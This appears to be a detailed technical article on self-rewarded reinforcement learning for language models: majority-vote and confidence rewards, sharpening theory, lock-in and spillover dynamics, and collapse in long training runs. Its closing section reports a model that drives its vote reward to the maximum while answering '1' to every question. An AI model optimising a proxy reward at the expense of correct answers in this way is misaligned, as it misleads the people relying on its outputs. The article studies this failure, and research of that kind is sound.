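# Reward Collapse and Reinforced Confident Error in Self-Rewarded Training

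## How a model is trained on its own agreement or confidence

Self-rewarded training is a way to improve a language model by reinforcement learning without supplying correct answers. The model responds to each training question several times, a program computes a reward from those responses, and the training step makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward measures either how much the responses agree or how much probability the model gave to its own words. Researchers published a series of these methods in 2025, mostly for mathematics questions with a short final answer, under names such as "test-time reinforcement learning" and "reinforcement learning from internal feedback". Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning needs an answer key or a checking program, which is expensive to produce, and for questions beyond human expertise, possibly nobody can write one.

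Accuracy often rises early in such training and later falls, while the reward computed from the model's own outputs stays high or keeps rising. "Collapse" here means that lasting fall in accuracy. Two other failures have similar names. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (2023) describes a flaw in reward models trained on human rankings, which end up producing the same distribution of scores for every prompt. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how successive models degrade when trained on text that earlier models generated.

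### Sampling, scoring and updating

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the question and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples the next one from those probabilities, so the same question can yield different responses. In reinforcement learning, the model with its current parameters θ is called the policy, π. The probability of a whole response *y* to a question *x*, π(*y*|*x*), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

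A training step begins by sampling a group of responses to each question in a batch. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used groups of seven; Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used groups of 32. A reward function then gives each response a number *r*(*y*), and the program subtracts the average reward. What remains is the response's advantage, *A*(*y*). The parameters move in the direction

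$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big], \qquad A(y) = r(y) - \text{average reward for } x,$$

which raises the probability of responses that scored above the average and lowers the probability of the rest. A response gains nothing from a high reward if every other response to the question earned the same one, because all the advantages are then zero.

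Many of the experiments use a variant called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so that the scale of the reward stops mattering, and it limits how far a single update can go. It usually also includes a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from a reference model, typically the one that training started from. The quantity to maximise becomes

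$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as *p* puts more probability where *q* has little. The weight β tends to be small. Zhao and colleagues used 0.005 in their experiments, and Shafayat and colleagues used 0.001.

With a ground-truth reward, *r*(*y*) is 1 if the final answer matches a known correct answer and 0 otherwise. Self-rewarded training replaces only *r*(*y*), using a proxy reward that training maximises as a stand-in for correctness.

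### The majority-vote reward

The simplest proxy takes a vote. In the version that Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced, a program extracts the final answer from each response, finds the most common one, and treats it as if it were the correct answer. This stand-in answer is the pseudo-label. For *N* sampled responses the reward is

$$r_{\mathrm{mv}}(y_i) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{ans}(y_i) = \hat a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y_j)=a].$$

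In this "majority" vote, the most frequent answer wins even with far less than half the votes. Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 responses for the vote and trained on 32 of them. Shafayat and colleagues used one set of 32 for both, ignored responses with no readable answer, and dropped a question if none of its responses had one. Both designs repeat the vote at every step with responses from the current model, so a question's pseudo-label can change during training.

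*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a vote can be wrong. The first is chance. If the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.6 and a single wrong answer with probability 0.4, the wrong answer will still take at least five of eight votes about 17% of the time, and an outright majority of 64 votes about 4% of the time. Drawing more samples reduces this kind of error toward zero. The second reason is that the model's most probable answer is wrong, in which case drawing more samples makes the wrong result more likely.

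Voting also discards information. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that it reduces what may be dozens of responses to one consensus answer and discards every other answer, even if it is correct.

### Three confidence rewards

A confidence reward is computed from the probabilities the model assigned while writing, without using the final answer. No program has to extract or compare answers, so the method can also be used on tasks where voting makes no sense. In the notation used here, π<sub>t</sub> is the model's distribution over the next token at position *t*, |*y*| is the number of tokens in the response, *V* is the vocabulary, and *U* is the uniform distribution over *V*.

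Self-certainty, the reward that Zhao and colleagues used, is the average distance of the model's predictions from uniform guessing:

$$r_{\mathrm{sc}}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,\pi_t) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|}\sum_t\sum_{v\in V}\log\big(|V|\,\pi_t(v)\big).$$

The token-level entropy reward is the average entropy of those predictions with the sign reversed. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely:

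$$r_{\mathrm{ent}}(y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t H(\pi_t), \qquad H(\pi_t) = -\sum_{v\in V}\pi_t(v)\log \pi_t(v).$$

The length-normalised log-probability looks only at the tokens that the draw actually picked:

$$r_{\mathrm{lp}}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log \pi_t(y_t) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares all three and calls the last one "trajectory-level entropy", a name that several papers use. The paper adds the division by length to an earlier formula. Without this division, every additional token can only lower the score, which gives short responses an advantage unrelated to their quality.

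The three rewards are closely related but do not always rank responses alike. Take a vocabulary of four tokens and two distributions over it. The first, (0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03), puts most of its probability on one token. The second, (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01), splits nearly all of it between two. Their entropies are 0.43 and 0.79, so the entropy reward is higher for the first. Their self-certainty scores are 1.20 and 1.27, so self-certainty is slightly higher for the second, because it gives heavy weight to tokens with probabilities near zero. The log-probability depends on which token is sampled. It is –0.11 for the most likely token in the first distribution and –0.71 for either of the two leading tokens in the second. The expected log-probability at a given position equals the negative entropy, which is why those two rewards tend to behave similarly.

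### One question, eight responses

Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6. There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, but eight numbers are multiples of both, so the correct answer is 33. Forgetting the overlap gives 41. The model gives eight responses, of which five end in 41, two end in 33, and one ends in 25 because it counts only the multiples of 4. The table shows the reward for each response, with an arrow indicating whether the training step raises or lowers its probability. The confidence scores are illustrative.

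| Response | Final answer | Ground-truth | Majority-vote | Self-certainty | Token-level entropy | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 0 ↓ | 1 ↑ | 18.9 ↑ | –0.22 ↑ | –0.21 ↑ |
| 2 | 41 | 0 ↓ | 1 ↑ | 18.4 ↑ | –0.25 ↑ | –0.24 ↑ |
| 3 | 41 | 0 ↓ | 1 ↑ | 17.3 ↓ | –0.29 ↑ | –0.26 ↑ |
| 4 | 41 | 0 ↓ | 1 ↑ | 17.9 ↑ | –0.27 ↑ | –0.30 ↑ |
| 5 | 41 | 0 ↓ | 1 ↑ | 16.8 ↓ | –0.38 ↓ | –0.41 ↓ |
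| 6 | 33 | 1 ↑ | 0 ↓ | 17.5 ↓ | –0.36 ↓ | –0.35 ↓ |
| 7 | 33 | 1 ↑ | 0 ↓ | 18.1 ↑ | –0.30 ↑ | –0.28 ↑ |
| 8 | 25 | 0 ↓ | 0 ↓ | 16.3 ↓ | –0.49 ↓ | –0.55 ↓ |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.625 | 17.65 | –0.32 | –0.325 |

The ground-truth reward gives the two correct responses an advantage of +0.75 each and the six wrong ones –0.25 each. The majority-vote reward instead gives +0.375 to each of the five responses ending in 41 and –0.625 to each of the other three, including both correct ones. The update therefore raises the answer share of 41 (the probability that a sampled response ends in it), which makes 41 more likely to win the next vote on this question. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same failure, in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and its share of the votes grows from round to round.

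The confidence rewards are less uniform because they score the whole text, not just the final answer. Training on them lowers the probability of response 5, which reaches 41 hesitantly, and raises that of response 7, which reaches 33 fluently. But in this example, responses ending in 41 still get most of the reinforcement. Under the log-probability reward, their advantages sum to about +0.2, compared with about +0.02 for the responses ending in 33.

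### What researchers measure

The usual measure of accuracy is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled response is correct. Researchers estimate it by averaging over many samples, so "avg@32" means pass@1 estimated from 32 responses per question. In the example, pass@1 is 2/8, or 25%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* samples is correct. Two responses picked at random from the eight include a correct one 46% of the time, and all eight always do. Maj@k is the chance that the most common answer among *k* samples is correct. For this group of eight, it is zero. These measures can diverge. If a model that occasionally gave the correct answer, 33, starts answering 41 every time, its pass@8 falls while its maj@8 stays the same.

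Some measures check the proxy reward itself against an answer key that is not used in training. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) define label accuracy as the fraction of questions whose pseudo-label is correct, and reward accuracy as the fraction of responses whose proxy reward equals the reward that the key would give. Confidence rewards involve no vote, so for these they measure how often the most confident response to each question is correct. In the example, the label accuracy is 0 and the reward accuracy is 1/8, because only the response ending in 25 gets the reward that the key would give.

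Policy entropy is the average of *H*(π<sub>t</sub>) over all questions and token positions, and it falls as the model becomes more certain of each next token. It measures variety in wording rather than in answers. A model can phrase its reasoning in many ways and still answer 41 every time. The KL divergence is used both as a penalty and as a measure of drift. Shafayat and colleagues track its average per token between the model in training and the base model, which is the model as it was after pretraining.

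### Why agreement and confidence might stand in for correctness

Neither kind of self-assigned reward uses the correct answer, so the case for them rests on a correlation with correctness. Shafayat and colleagues observe that answers on which a model's samples agree are more often correct, and that a majority vote usually beats a single response. The intuition is that a problem typically has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so if mistakes are unrelated to each other, they scatter while the correct responses agree. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue for confidence on the grounds that models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar or difficult questions, and that earlier work had found self-certainty useful for choosing among candidate answers.

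The first results were encouraging. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics, on the 30 questions of the AIME 2024 competition without their answers, and its pass@1 on those questions rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with self-certainty as the only reward, and its score on the MATH500 test set rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. The same training with correct answers reached 63.6%.

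The AIME score rose even though only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct at the start. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to what they call a "lucky hit", in which a wrong response correctly gets a reward of 0 because it differs from the wrong pseudo-label. The model's errors were so scattered that its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions, and reward accuracy was therefore 92%. Rewards are wrong only when the pseudo-label is wrong, and then only for the responses that match it and for the correct responses. The eight responses above have a low reward accuracy because their errors coincide.

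However, the 92% doesn't show that the rewarded responses are correct. Suppose that out of 100 responses, 10 share the wrong pseudo-label, 3 are correct and 87 are wrong in other ways. The reward accuracy is 87%, yet every response that the update makes more likely is wrong. Lucky hits only make the rewards of zero more reliable. More generally, the correlation holds on average over many questions, but each update acts on one question, where a tempting mistake like the forgotten overlap can easily outnumber the right answer. Researchers also measured the correlation in models not yet trained to agree with themselves.

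Both ideas are older than language models. Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), proposed rewarding a classifier for low entropy on unlabelled examples, alongside ordinary training on labelled ones. Dong-Hyun Lee's pseudo-label method of 2013 used a network's own predictions on unlabelled data as training labels. The drawback came to be called confirmation bias, in which the network fits its own mistakes, grows more confident in them and becomes harder to correct. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), measured its effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with 4,000 labelled examples. Plain pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 11.4%. Training on blends of pairs of images and their labels, which makes a network less confident, cut that to 7.2%. With only 500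 labels, blending was not enough, and they also had to guarantee a minimum number of correctly labelled images in every training batch, which self-rewarded training cannot do because it has no labelled examples.

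## Theory for a single question: why training favours the answer the model already prefers

The outcome of self-rewarded training depends heavily on the probabilities the model starts with. In the simplest case, the model trains on one question, and the mathematics shows how fast the initially most probable answer comes to dominate, what could stop it, and how often another answer wins by chance.

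### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask why a model should improve by training on its own output, which gives it no new information. They propose that a good response can be the model's most probable one and still rarely appear in samples, because the model spreads its probability over an enormous number of responses. Computing the probability of a finished response is easy, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

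The model can therefore act as its own verifier: training moves probability towards the responses that score highest on a self-reward computed from the model's own probabilities. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening. A fully sharpened model responds to a question *x* with

$$\hat\pi(x) \approx \arg\max_{y}\; r_{\mathrm{self}}(y\mid x;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}).$$

Their theorems use the simplest self-reward, the log-probability of the whole response under the base model. They call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of questions, it gives the base model's most probable response with probability at least 1 − δ. This definition doesn't require the response to be correct. It is a separate, empirical claim that sharpening improves answers because the responses a model scores highest tend to be correct.

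Different self-rewards can favour different answers even when they are computed from the same model probabilities. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer in one stock phrasing with probability 5%, and the right answer in a hundred phrasings with probability 0.6% each. The right answer has an answer share of 60%, but the most probable single response is wrong. Sharpening would therefore converge on the wrong answer if the reward is log-probability and on the right answer if it is majority vote.

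Training can reinforce only what turns up in the samples. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over questions of one divided by the probability of the most probable response *y*\*:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

If the most probable response has probability 1/1,000 on every question, the coefficient is 1,000. A batch of 1,000 samples then includes that response 63% of the time, and a batch of 3,000 includes it 95% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws samples and reads their probabilities needs a total number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient.

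Their supervised variant draws *N* responses to each question, keeps the most probable one, and fine-tunes the model on the results. It produces a sharpened model after a number of samples of order

$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\epsilon^2},$$

where |Π| is the number of models that training could produce and ρ is the chance of failure it tolerates. For a fixed δ this matches the worst-case limit up to logarithmic factors, so no method that draws equally many samples for every question can do much better.

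The reinforcement-learning variant maximises the self-reward minus a KL penalty of weight β against the base model. Its exact optimum raises every probability to a power and rescales:

$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

This exaggerates whatever differences exist. If two responses have probabilities of 10% and 9%, training with β = 0.1 makes the first 3.2 times as likely as the second, and β = 0.01 makes it more than 40,000 times as likely. But if the probabilities are 10% and 9.9%, β = 0.01 gives a ratio of only 2.8. The guarantee for this variant therefore requires the best response to be at least 1 + γ times as probable as any other, and the number of samples needed grows as 1/γ². The supervised variant needs no margin because it keeps the better response whenever both are in the batch.

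Reinforcement learning has the advantage that it can explore, deliberately trying responses that the base model rarely samples. Huang and colleagues show that exploration can remove the dependence on coverage, and that for one simple family of models it reduces the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial. Exploration helps to find the response the model prefers, but it doesn't check whether that response is correct.

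The experiments support the empirical claim unevenly. Fine-tuning Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on the most probable of 50 responses raised its accuracy on the MATH problems by 19% relative to the original model's greedy output (the response built by always taking the most likely next token). On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the gain was under 2%. Huang and colleagues chose pairs of models and tasks that had already looked promising and reported the best checkpoint of each run, so these figures are biased upward. When they selected among samples without training the model, accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples *N* grew. They attribute some of these drops, such as the one with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to a base model so weak that its probabilities were a poor guide to correctness, and others to a bias towards short responses.

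### The majority-vote update

He and colleagues work out what sharpening does under a majority-vote reward. Fix a question and its pseudo-label, so that *r*(*y*) is 1 for responses ending in that answer and 0 for the rest. Training seeks the distribution π that maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty of weight β. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the derivative of this objective with respect to each π(*y*) has to equal the same constant at the maximum. This means that *r*(*y*) – β log(π(*y*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)) is the same for every response, and therefore

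$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight of every response that ends in the pseudo-label grows by a factor of e<sup>1/β</sup>, and the others keep their weight. If *p* is the answer share of the pseudo-label, its odds grow by the same factor:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

He et al. then make the updated model the reference for the next step. For example, a model might give a wrong answer 40% probability, the right answer 35%, and other answers the remaining 25%. With β = 1, each full step multiplies the odds of that wrong answer by about 2.72.

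| Full steps | Wrong answer, reference reset each step | Right answer | Other answers | Wrong answer, reference fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% | 64% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% | 64% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% | 64% |

The leading wrong answer's lead over the right answer grows from five to 89 percentage points in three steps. Because all answers that lose the vote get the same reward, the right answer's probability shrinks at exactly the same rate as those of the other minority answers and stays 1.4 times their total.

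The last column shows how much the outcome depends on the reference model. Huang and colleagues keep it fixed, as do some practical methods. For example, the method in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) penalises distance from the initial policy. With a fixed reference, the first full step reaches the optimum, so more training on the same pseudo-label leaves the wrong answer at 64%.

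In principle, then, a fixed reference prevents complete takeover. Whether it does so in practice depends on β. Write *z* for the logarithm of the pseudo-label's odds and *z*<sub>0</sub> for its starting value. The gradient of the penalised objective with respect to *z* is

$$p(1-p)\big[1-\beta(z-z_0)\big].$$

The 1 in the brackets comes from the reward, and the other term comes from the penalty. They cancel when *z* has risen by 1/β. For β = 1, that is a rise of 1, which takes the wrong answer from 40% to 64%. For β = 0.001, the weight that Shafayat and colleagues used, it is a rise of 1,000. A rise of only 7.3 takes the wrong answer from 40% to 99.9%, and the penalty term is then still less than 1% of the reward term. Capping the wrong answer at 90% would require a β of about 0.38, several hundred times the usual setting.

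### Whether the leading share must reach 1

He et al. prove a convergence theorem for the repeated update. They assume that the majority answer never changes and that its share *p* rises at every step. Then *p* converges geometrically to 1, with the remaining gap multiplied by e<sup>–1/β</sup> at each step. In the limit the model gives only responses that end in the initial majority answer, in the same relative proportions as at the start.

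As stated, the assumptions are too weak. A share can rise at every step and still level off: the sequence 40%, 50%, 55%, 57.5% and so on, which halves its distance to 60% each time, never passes 60%. The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger condition. It requires every real update to cover at least some fixed fraction, η<sub>min</sub>, of the distance to the full step. With that condition, *p* does converge to 1, and near the end the gap shrinks each step by a factor of at most

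$$1-\eta_{\min}\big(1-e^{-1/\beta}\big).$$

The stated rate of e<sup>–1/β</sup> holds only if every update completes the full step. With β = 0.001, training would then finish in a single update, which does not happen in any actual run.

Plain gradient steps need not meet the stronger condition either. If each answer has its own adjustable score, the change in *z* is proportional to *p*(1 – *p*), which shrinks as *p* approaches 1, so each update covers a smaller fraction of the full step. Training still moves in the direction given by the theorem, but the gap closes in proportion to one over the number of steps instead of geometrically.

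He et al. also tested this directly by training a model on one MATH problem at a time, for four problems, with 1,024 responses per vote to reduce the effect of chance. The majority answer stayed the same throughout training. Its probability started between 7% and 15%, rose at each of the first ten steps, and reached 98.5% to 99.8% by step 50. Between steps 20 and 50, the remaining gap to 100% shrank by roughly 8% to 12% per step on average. The model therefore converged on all four problems, but at a rate far from the one in the theorem.

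If training makes the model settle on its initially most common answer to every question, pass@1 ends at the model's initial majority-vote accuracy. Suppose a model trains on 100 questions that do not affect one another. On 60 of them, the right answer is the most common, with a 50% share of responses. On the other 40, the right answer has a 20% share and trails a wrong answer. Pass@1 starts at 38% and ends at 60%, although the model has not corrected any question on which it initially favoured a wrong answer. If the 60 settle sooner than the 40, pass@1 first climbs to 68%, then falls to 60% as the remaining correct responses to the 40 disappear. Sharpening on each question separately can thus account for an early gain followed by a partial decline.

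The single-question theory does not easily account for a total collapse. In another experiment, He and colleagues computed rewards from a single initial vote on each of 1,024 questions and then made 1,024 updates with those rewards. The majority-vote reward reached 1.0, as the theory predicts, but accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero. Sharpening each question independently would have preserved the answers the model already had right, so training on some questions must have affected answers to others, or changed the model as a whole.

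The theory is less complete for confidence rewards. He and colleagues sketch an extension that assumes a more probable response always earns a higher reward. This holds if the reward is the response's raw probability, but not if it is the length-normalised log-probability. For example, a response of two tokens with probability 0.5 each has a total probability of 25% and an average log-probability of –0.69. One of 20 tokens with probability 0.9 each has a total probability of 12% but an average of –0.11, so the less probable response earns the higher reward. The sketch also leaves out self-certainty. Training on length-normalised log-probability or self-certainty still favours confident next-token predictions, but the argument does not establish which response the model ends up preferring.

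### Two stable outcomes and a tipping point

The full-step calculation treats the pseudo-label as given. In training, the model's current samples choose it, and with two possible answers the average effect of that choice has a simple formula. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, considers three samples per step. Let *p* be the share of answer A and 1 – *p* the share of answer B. If one sample is A, then A loses the vote only when both other samples are B, which has probability (1 – *p*)². If one sample is B, then B loses with probability *p*². The difference between the two chances of winning is *p*² – (1 – *p*)² = 2*p* – 1, and the average push on the log-odds of A is

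$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This drift is zero at *p* = 0, 1/2 and 1. At *p* = 0.6 it is +0.048, so A's share grows, and at *p* = 0.4 it is −0.048, so A's share shrinks. The tie at 1/2 is therefore unstable, and any small lead tends to widen. The points 0 and 1 are stable, so a share near either one returns to it after a small disturbance. Ding finds the same pattern for larger groups and for rewards divided by their standard deviation, as in GRPO.

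Under a ground-truth reward, the corresponding drift for the right answer is *p*(1 – *p*), which is positive everywhere between 0 and 1. A right answer with 10% probability still tends to become more likely, though more slowly than one with 50%. Replacing the answer key with a vote multiplies the drift by 2*p* – 1, which is negative when the right answer is in the minority, so training then tends to make that answer less likely.

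The tipping point can differ from one half. *CoRE* (2026) analyses a related consensus rule that scores responses by how many there are and how strongly they support one another. This rule also has two stable outcomes with an unstable point between them, but that point shifts in favour of the group with stronger internal agreement. A tight cluster of responses can therefore beat a slightly larger, looser one, regardless of which is correct.

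### When chance decides

The drift is weak near a tie and the votes are noisy, so a few lucky votes early on can push the question past the tipping point. If the wrong and right answers from the earlier example share all the probability in the ratio 40 to 35, the drift is 0.017, about a sixth of its maximum. With the original shares of 40% and 35%, the right answer gets more votes than the wrong one in 36% of groups of eight and ties with it in another 16%.

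Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often that happens. They study questions whose answers are single tokens, such as the letters of a multiple-choice test. A question locks in when one answer first reaches a set probability, 95% in their experiments. Let ζ be the log of the leader's probability divided by the runner-up's. Close to a tie, one training step changes this gap by approximately

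$$\zeta_{k+1}-\zeta_k = \eta\,(r\,\zeta_k+\text{noise}_k),$$

where η is the effective step size, *r* is the rate at which a lead feeds on itself, and the noise has mean zero and variance *v*. Counting the possible votes gives both constants. For two answers and groups of eight, *r* = 105/256 and *v* = 203/1024.

Every step multiplies the existing gap by about 1 + η*r*, including whatever noise it has already absorbed. Noise from the first few votes therefore counts the most, and later noise matters less and less by comparison. Adding up all the noise with those diminishing weights gives a total variance of η*v*/(2*r*), measured on the scale of the starting gap. The runner-up wins if this accumulated noise is large enough to overturn the initial gap ζ<sub>0</sub>:

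$$P(\text{runner-up wins})\approx\Phi^{c}\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right),\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\frac{v}{2r}.$$

Here Φ<sup>c</sup>(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*. Hwang and colleagues prove this lock-in law in the limit of small steps. When there are other answers in the background, *r* and *v* change as those answers lose probability. σ̄ then becomes an integral over the course of the race, but the law keeps the same form. The chance that any background answer wins goes to zero as the steps get smaller.

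In the two-answer example, ζ<sub>0</sub> is log(40/35), or 0.13, and σ̄ is 0.49. With an effective step of 0.1, the right answer wins about 20% of the time despite starting behind. The chance is 3% with a step of 0.02 and 31% with a step of 0.3. As the step grows, the initial order matters less and the odds move closer to even. The same law applies when the right answer starts slightly ahead, so noise also causes it to lose some of the time.

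Chance can change the leading answer only early in training. In 90% of simulated runs with a step of 0.02, the leading answer last changed long before the typical run locked in. Hwang and colleagues kept training on some sets of questions for 300 steps, and none of the 1,792 questions that had locked in switched to another answer. Other researchers have observed much the same on mathematics problems.

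### How shared parameters shift the odds

In the law above, each answer has its own adjustable score, called a logit. In a neural network, the logits all depend on the same parameters, so an update that lowers one answer's logit also changes the others. A matrix called the kernel records how strongly an update to each logit affects every other logit, and researchers can compute it from the model's gradients before training.

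A question may have two leading answers, B and D, and several weaker ones. The weaker answers keep losing votes, so training keeps pushing their logits down. If D's logit depends more than B's on the parameters that also set those logits, each push lowers D's logit too. Hwang and colleagues call this spillover. It can make B the favourite even if D starts slightly ahead.

Spillover enters the formula as a shift *B<sub>K</sub>* in the starting gap:

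$$P(\text{runner-up wins})\approx\Phi^{c}\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0+B_K}{\bar\sigma_K\sqrt{\eta}}\right).$$

In the earlier example, with a step of 0.1 and the same noise constant, a shift of −0.1 would raise the right answer's chance from 20% to 41%, while a shift of +0.1 would cut it to 7%. The shift comes from the network's wiring and does not depend on which answer is right.

Spillover does not shrink with the step size, but the noise does. With small enough steps, spillover determines which answer wins in almost every case except those that start very close to the displaced tipping point. In the experiments, the median spillover was 0.22 times the noise for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.73 times for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.12 times for Llama-3.2-1B. For the two smaller models, therefore, the initial ranking of two close answers did not reliably predict which would win.

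### Predictions made before training

Hwang and colleagues tested the theory on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with ten options. They chose 500 questions for each of three instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B) and had the models answer with a single letter, without written reasoning. Each run in the main experiments trained the model on one question until a letter reached 95%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions, so the model could end up correct on those questions only if the runner-up overtook the leading answer.

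Before any run, the researchers measured the kernel and simulated the training 2,000 times with the kernel held constant. They used the results to forecast the probability of each outcome, and did not change the forecasts afterwards. They evaluated the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. They scored only runs where the forecast chance of the leader losing was between 1% and 99%.

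The simulation had no constants fitted to the outcomes. It still predicted the winner better than a statistical model that Hwang and colleagues had fitted to results from the same experiments, using the initial gap, the largest probability and the entropy. The advantage was 0.057 to 0.084 points across new learning rates and group sizes, the other two models and a different optimiser. The table compares the simulation with the two formulas on runs where a check before training had indicated that no third answer would compete. Hwang and colleagues fixed the code for the spillover formula before comparing it with the outcomes, but computed its forecasts only after training.

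| Model | Runs | Simulation | Formula with spillover | Formula without spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2,256 | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,164 | 0.139 | 0.141 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 416 | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.172 |

For the two smaller models, the formula without spillover did about as well as always forecasting 50%. Including spillover made it nearly as accurate as the simulation. This is good evidence that the formula had been missing the effect of shared parameters, since the same explanation worked in two model families without any fitting.

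The forecasts were better at ranking questions by risk than at giving exact probabilities. They were too extreme for the two smaller models and too cautious for Qwen2.5-7B, and Hwang and colleagues do not claim they are calibrated. The check for a third contender flagged between 0.5% and 14% of the scored runs, depending on the setting. When three or more letters were close in those runs, a third letter won 31% to 61% of the time, which a formula for two leading letters cannot predict.

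The tests also leave out much of what happens when a model writes out its reasoning. With single-letter answers, the model's whole policy is ten probabilities, but many different texts can lead to the same mathematics answer, and training changes those texts too. The runs used no KL penalty and no limit on update size, and the largest model had 7 billion parameters. It is an open question whether a similar forecast would work for long written solutions.

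## Long training runs with a majority-vote reward

In several long runs on thousands of questions, accuracy fell almost to zero. Shafayat and colleagues described such a fall in 2025, and other groups saw it in 2026 with different models, data and settings. If training questions did not affect one another, accuracy would level off near the model's initial majority-vote accuracy.

### The rise and fall on DAPO

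Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems. DAPO has 17,398 problems, mostly from a training website for mathematics competitions. MATH-12K has 12,000 easier ones, and the third set has 919 problems from the AIME competitions of 1983 to 2023. Each training step used 16 questions with 32 responses each, and compared each response's reward with the average for the other 31 responses to the same question. A second run on each set based rewards on the correct answers instead of majority votes. The researchers tracked progress by average pass@1 on held-out problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the AMC competition.

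At its best, majority-vote training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on all three training sets. With MATH-12K and the old AIME problems, it matched the best score of ground-truth training. With DAPO, the two runs also rose together at first, but the majority-vote run peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the ground-truth run's eventual score. Its accuracy then collapsed on all three tests, while the ground-truth run kept improving slowly. The runs differed only in their reward, so long training alone does not explain the collapse. Accuracy also collapsed with MATH-12K when training continued beyond two passes through the set.

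At 16 questions per step, one pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps. The decline therefore began when the model had seen between a third and a little over half of the questions, each only once. Lock-in on a single question takes many votes on that question, so it cannot explain the decline. Training on earlier questions must have changed how the model answered new ones.

Just as accuracy fell, the vote reward rose suddenly towards its maximum, so the training was succeeding by the measure it optimized. The average KL divergence per token from the base model also jumped, which means that the model had started to write text the base model would hardly ever produce.

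### One answer for every question

Shafayat and colleagues read the model's outputs and found that, after 1,200 steps on DAPO, it wrote a few incoherent tokens and then gave 1 as its final answer to every question. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5 (the correct answer is 8), it wrote the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1.

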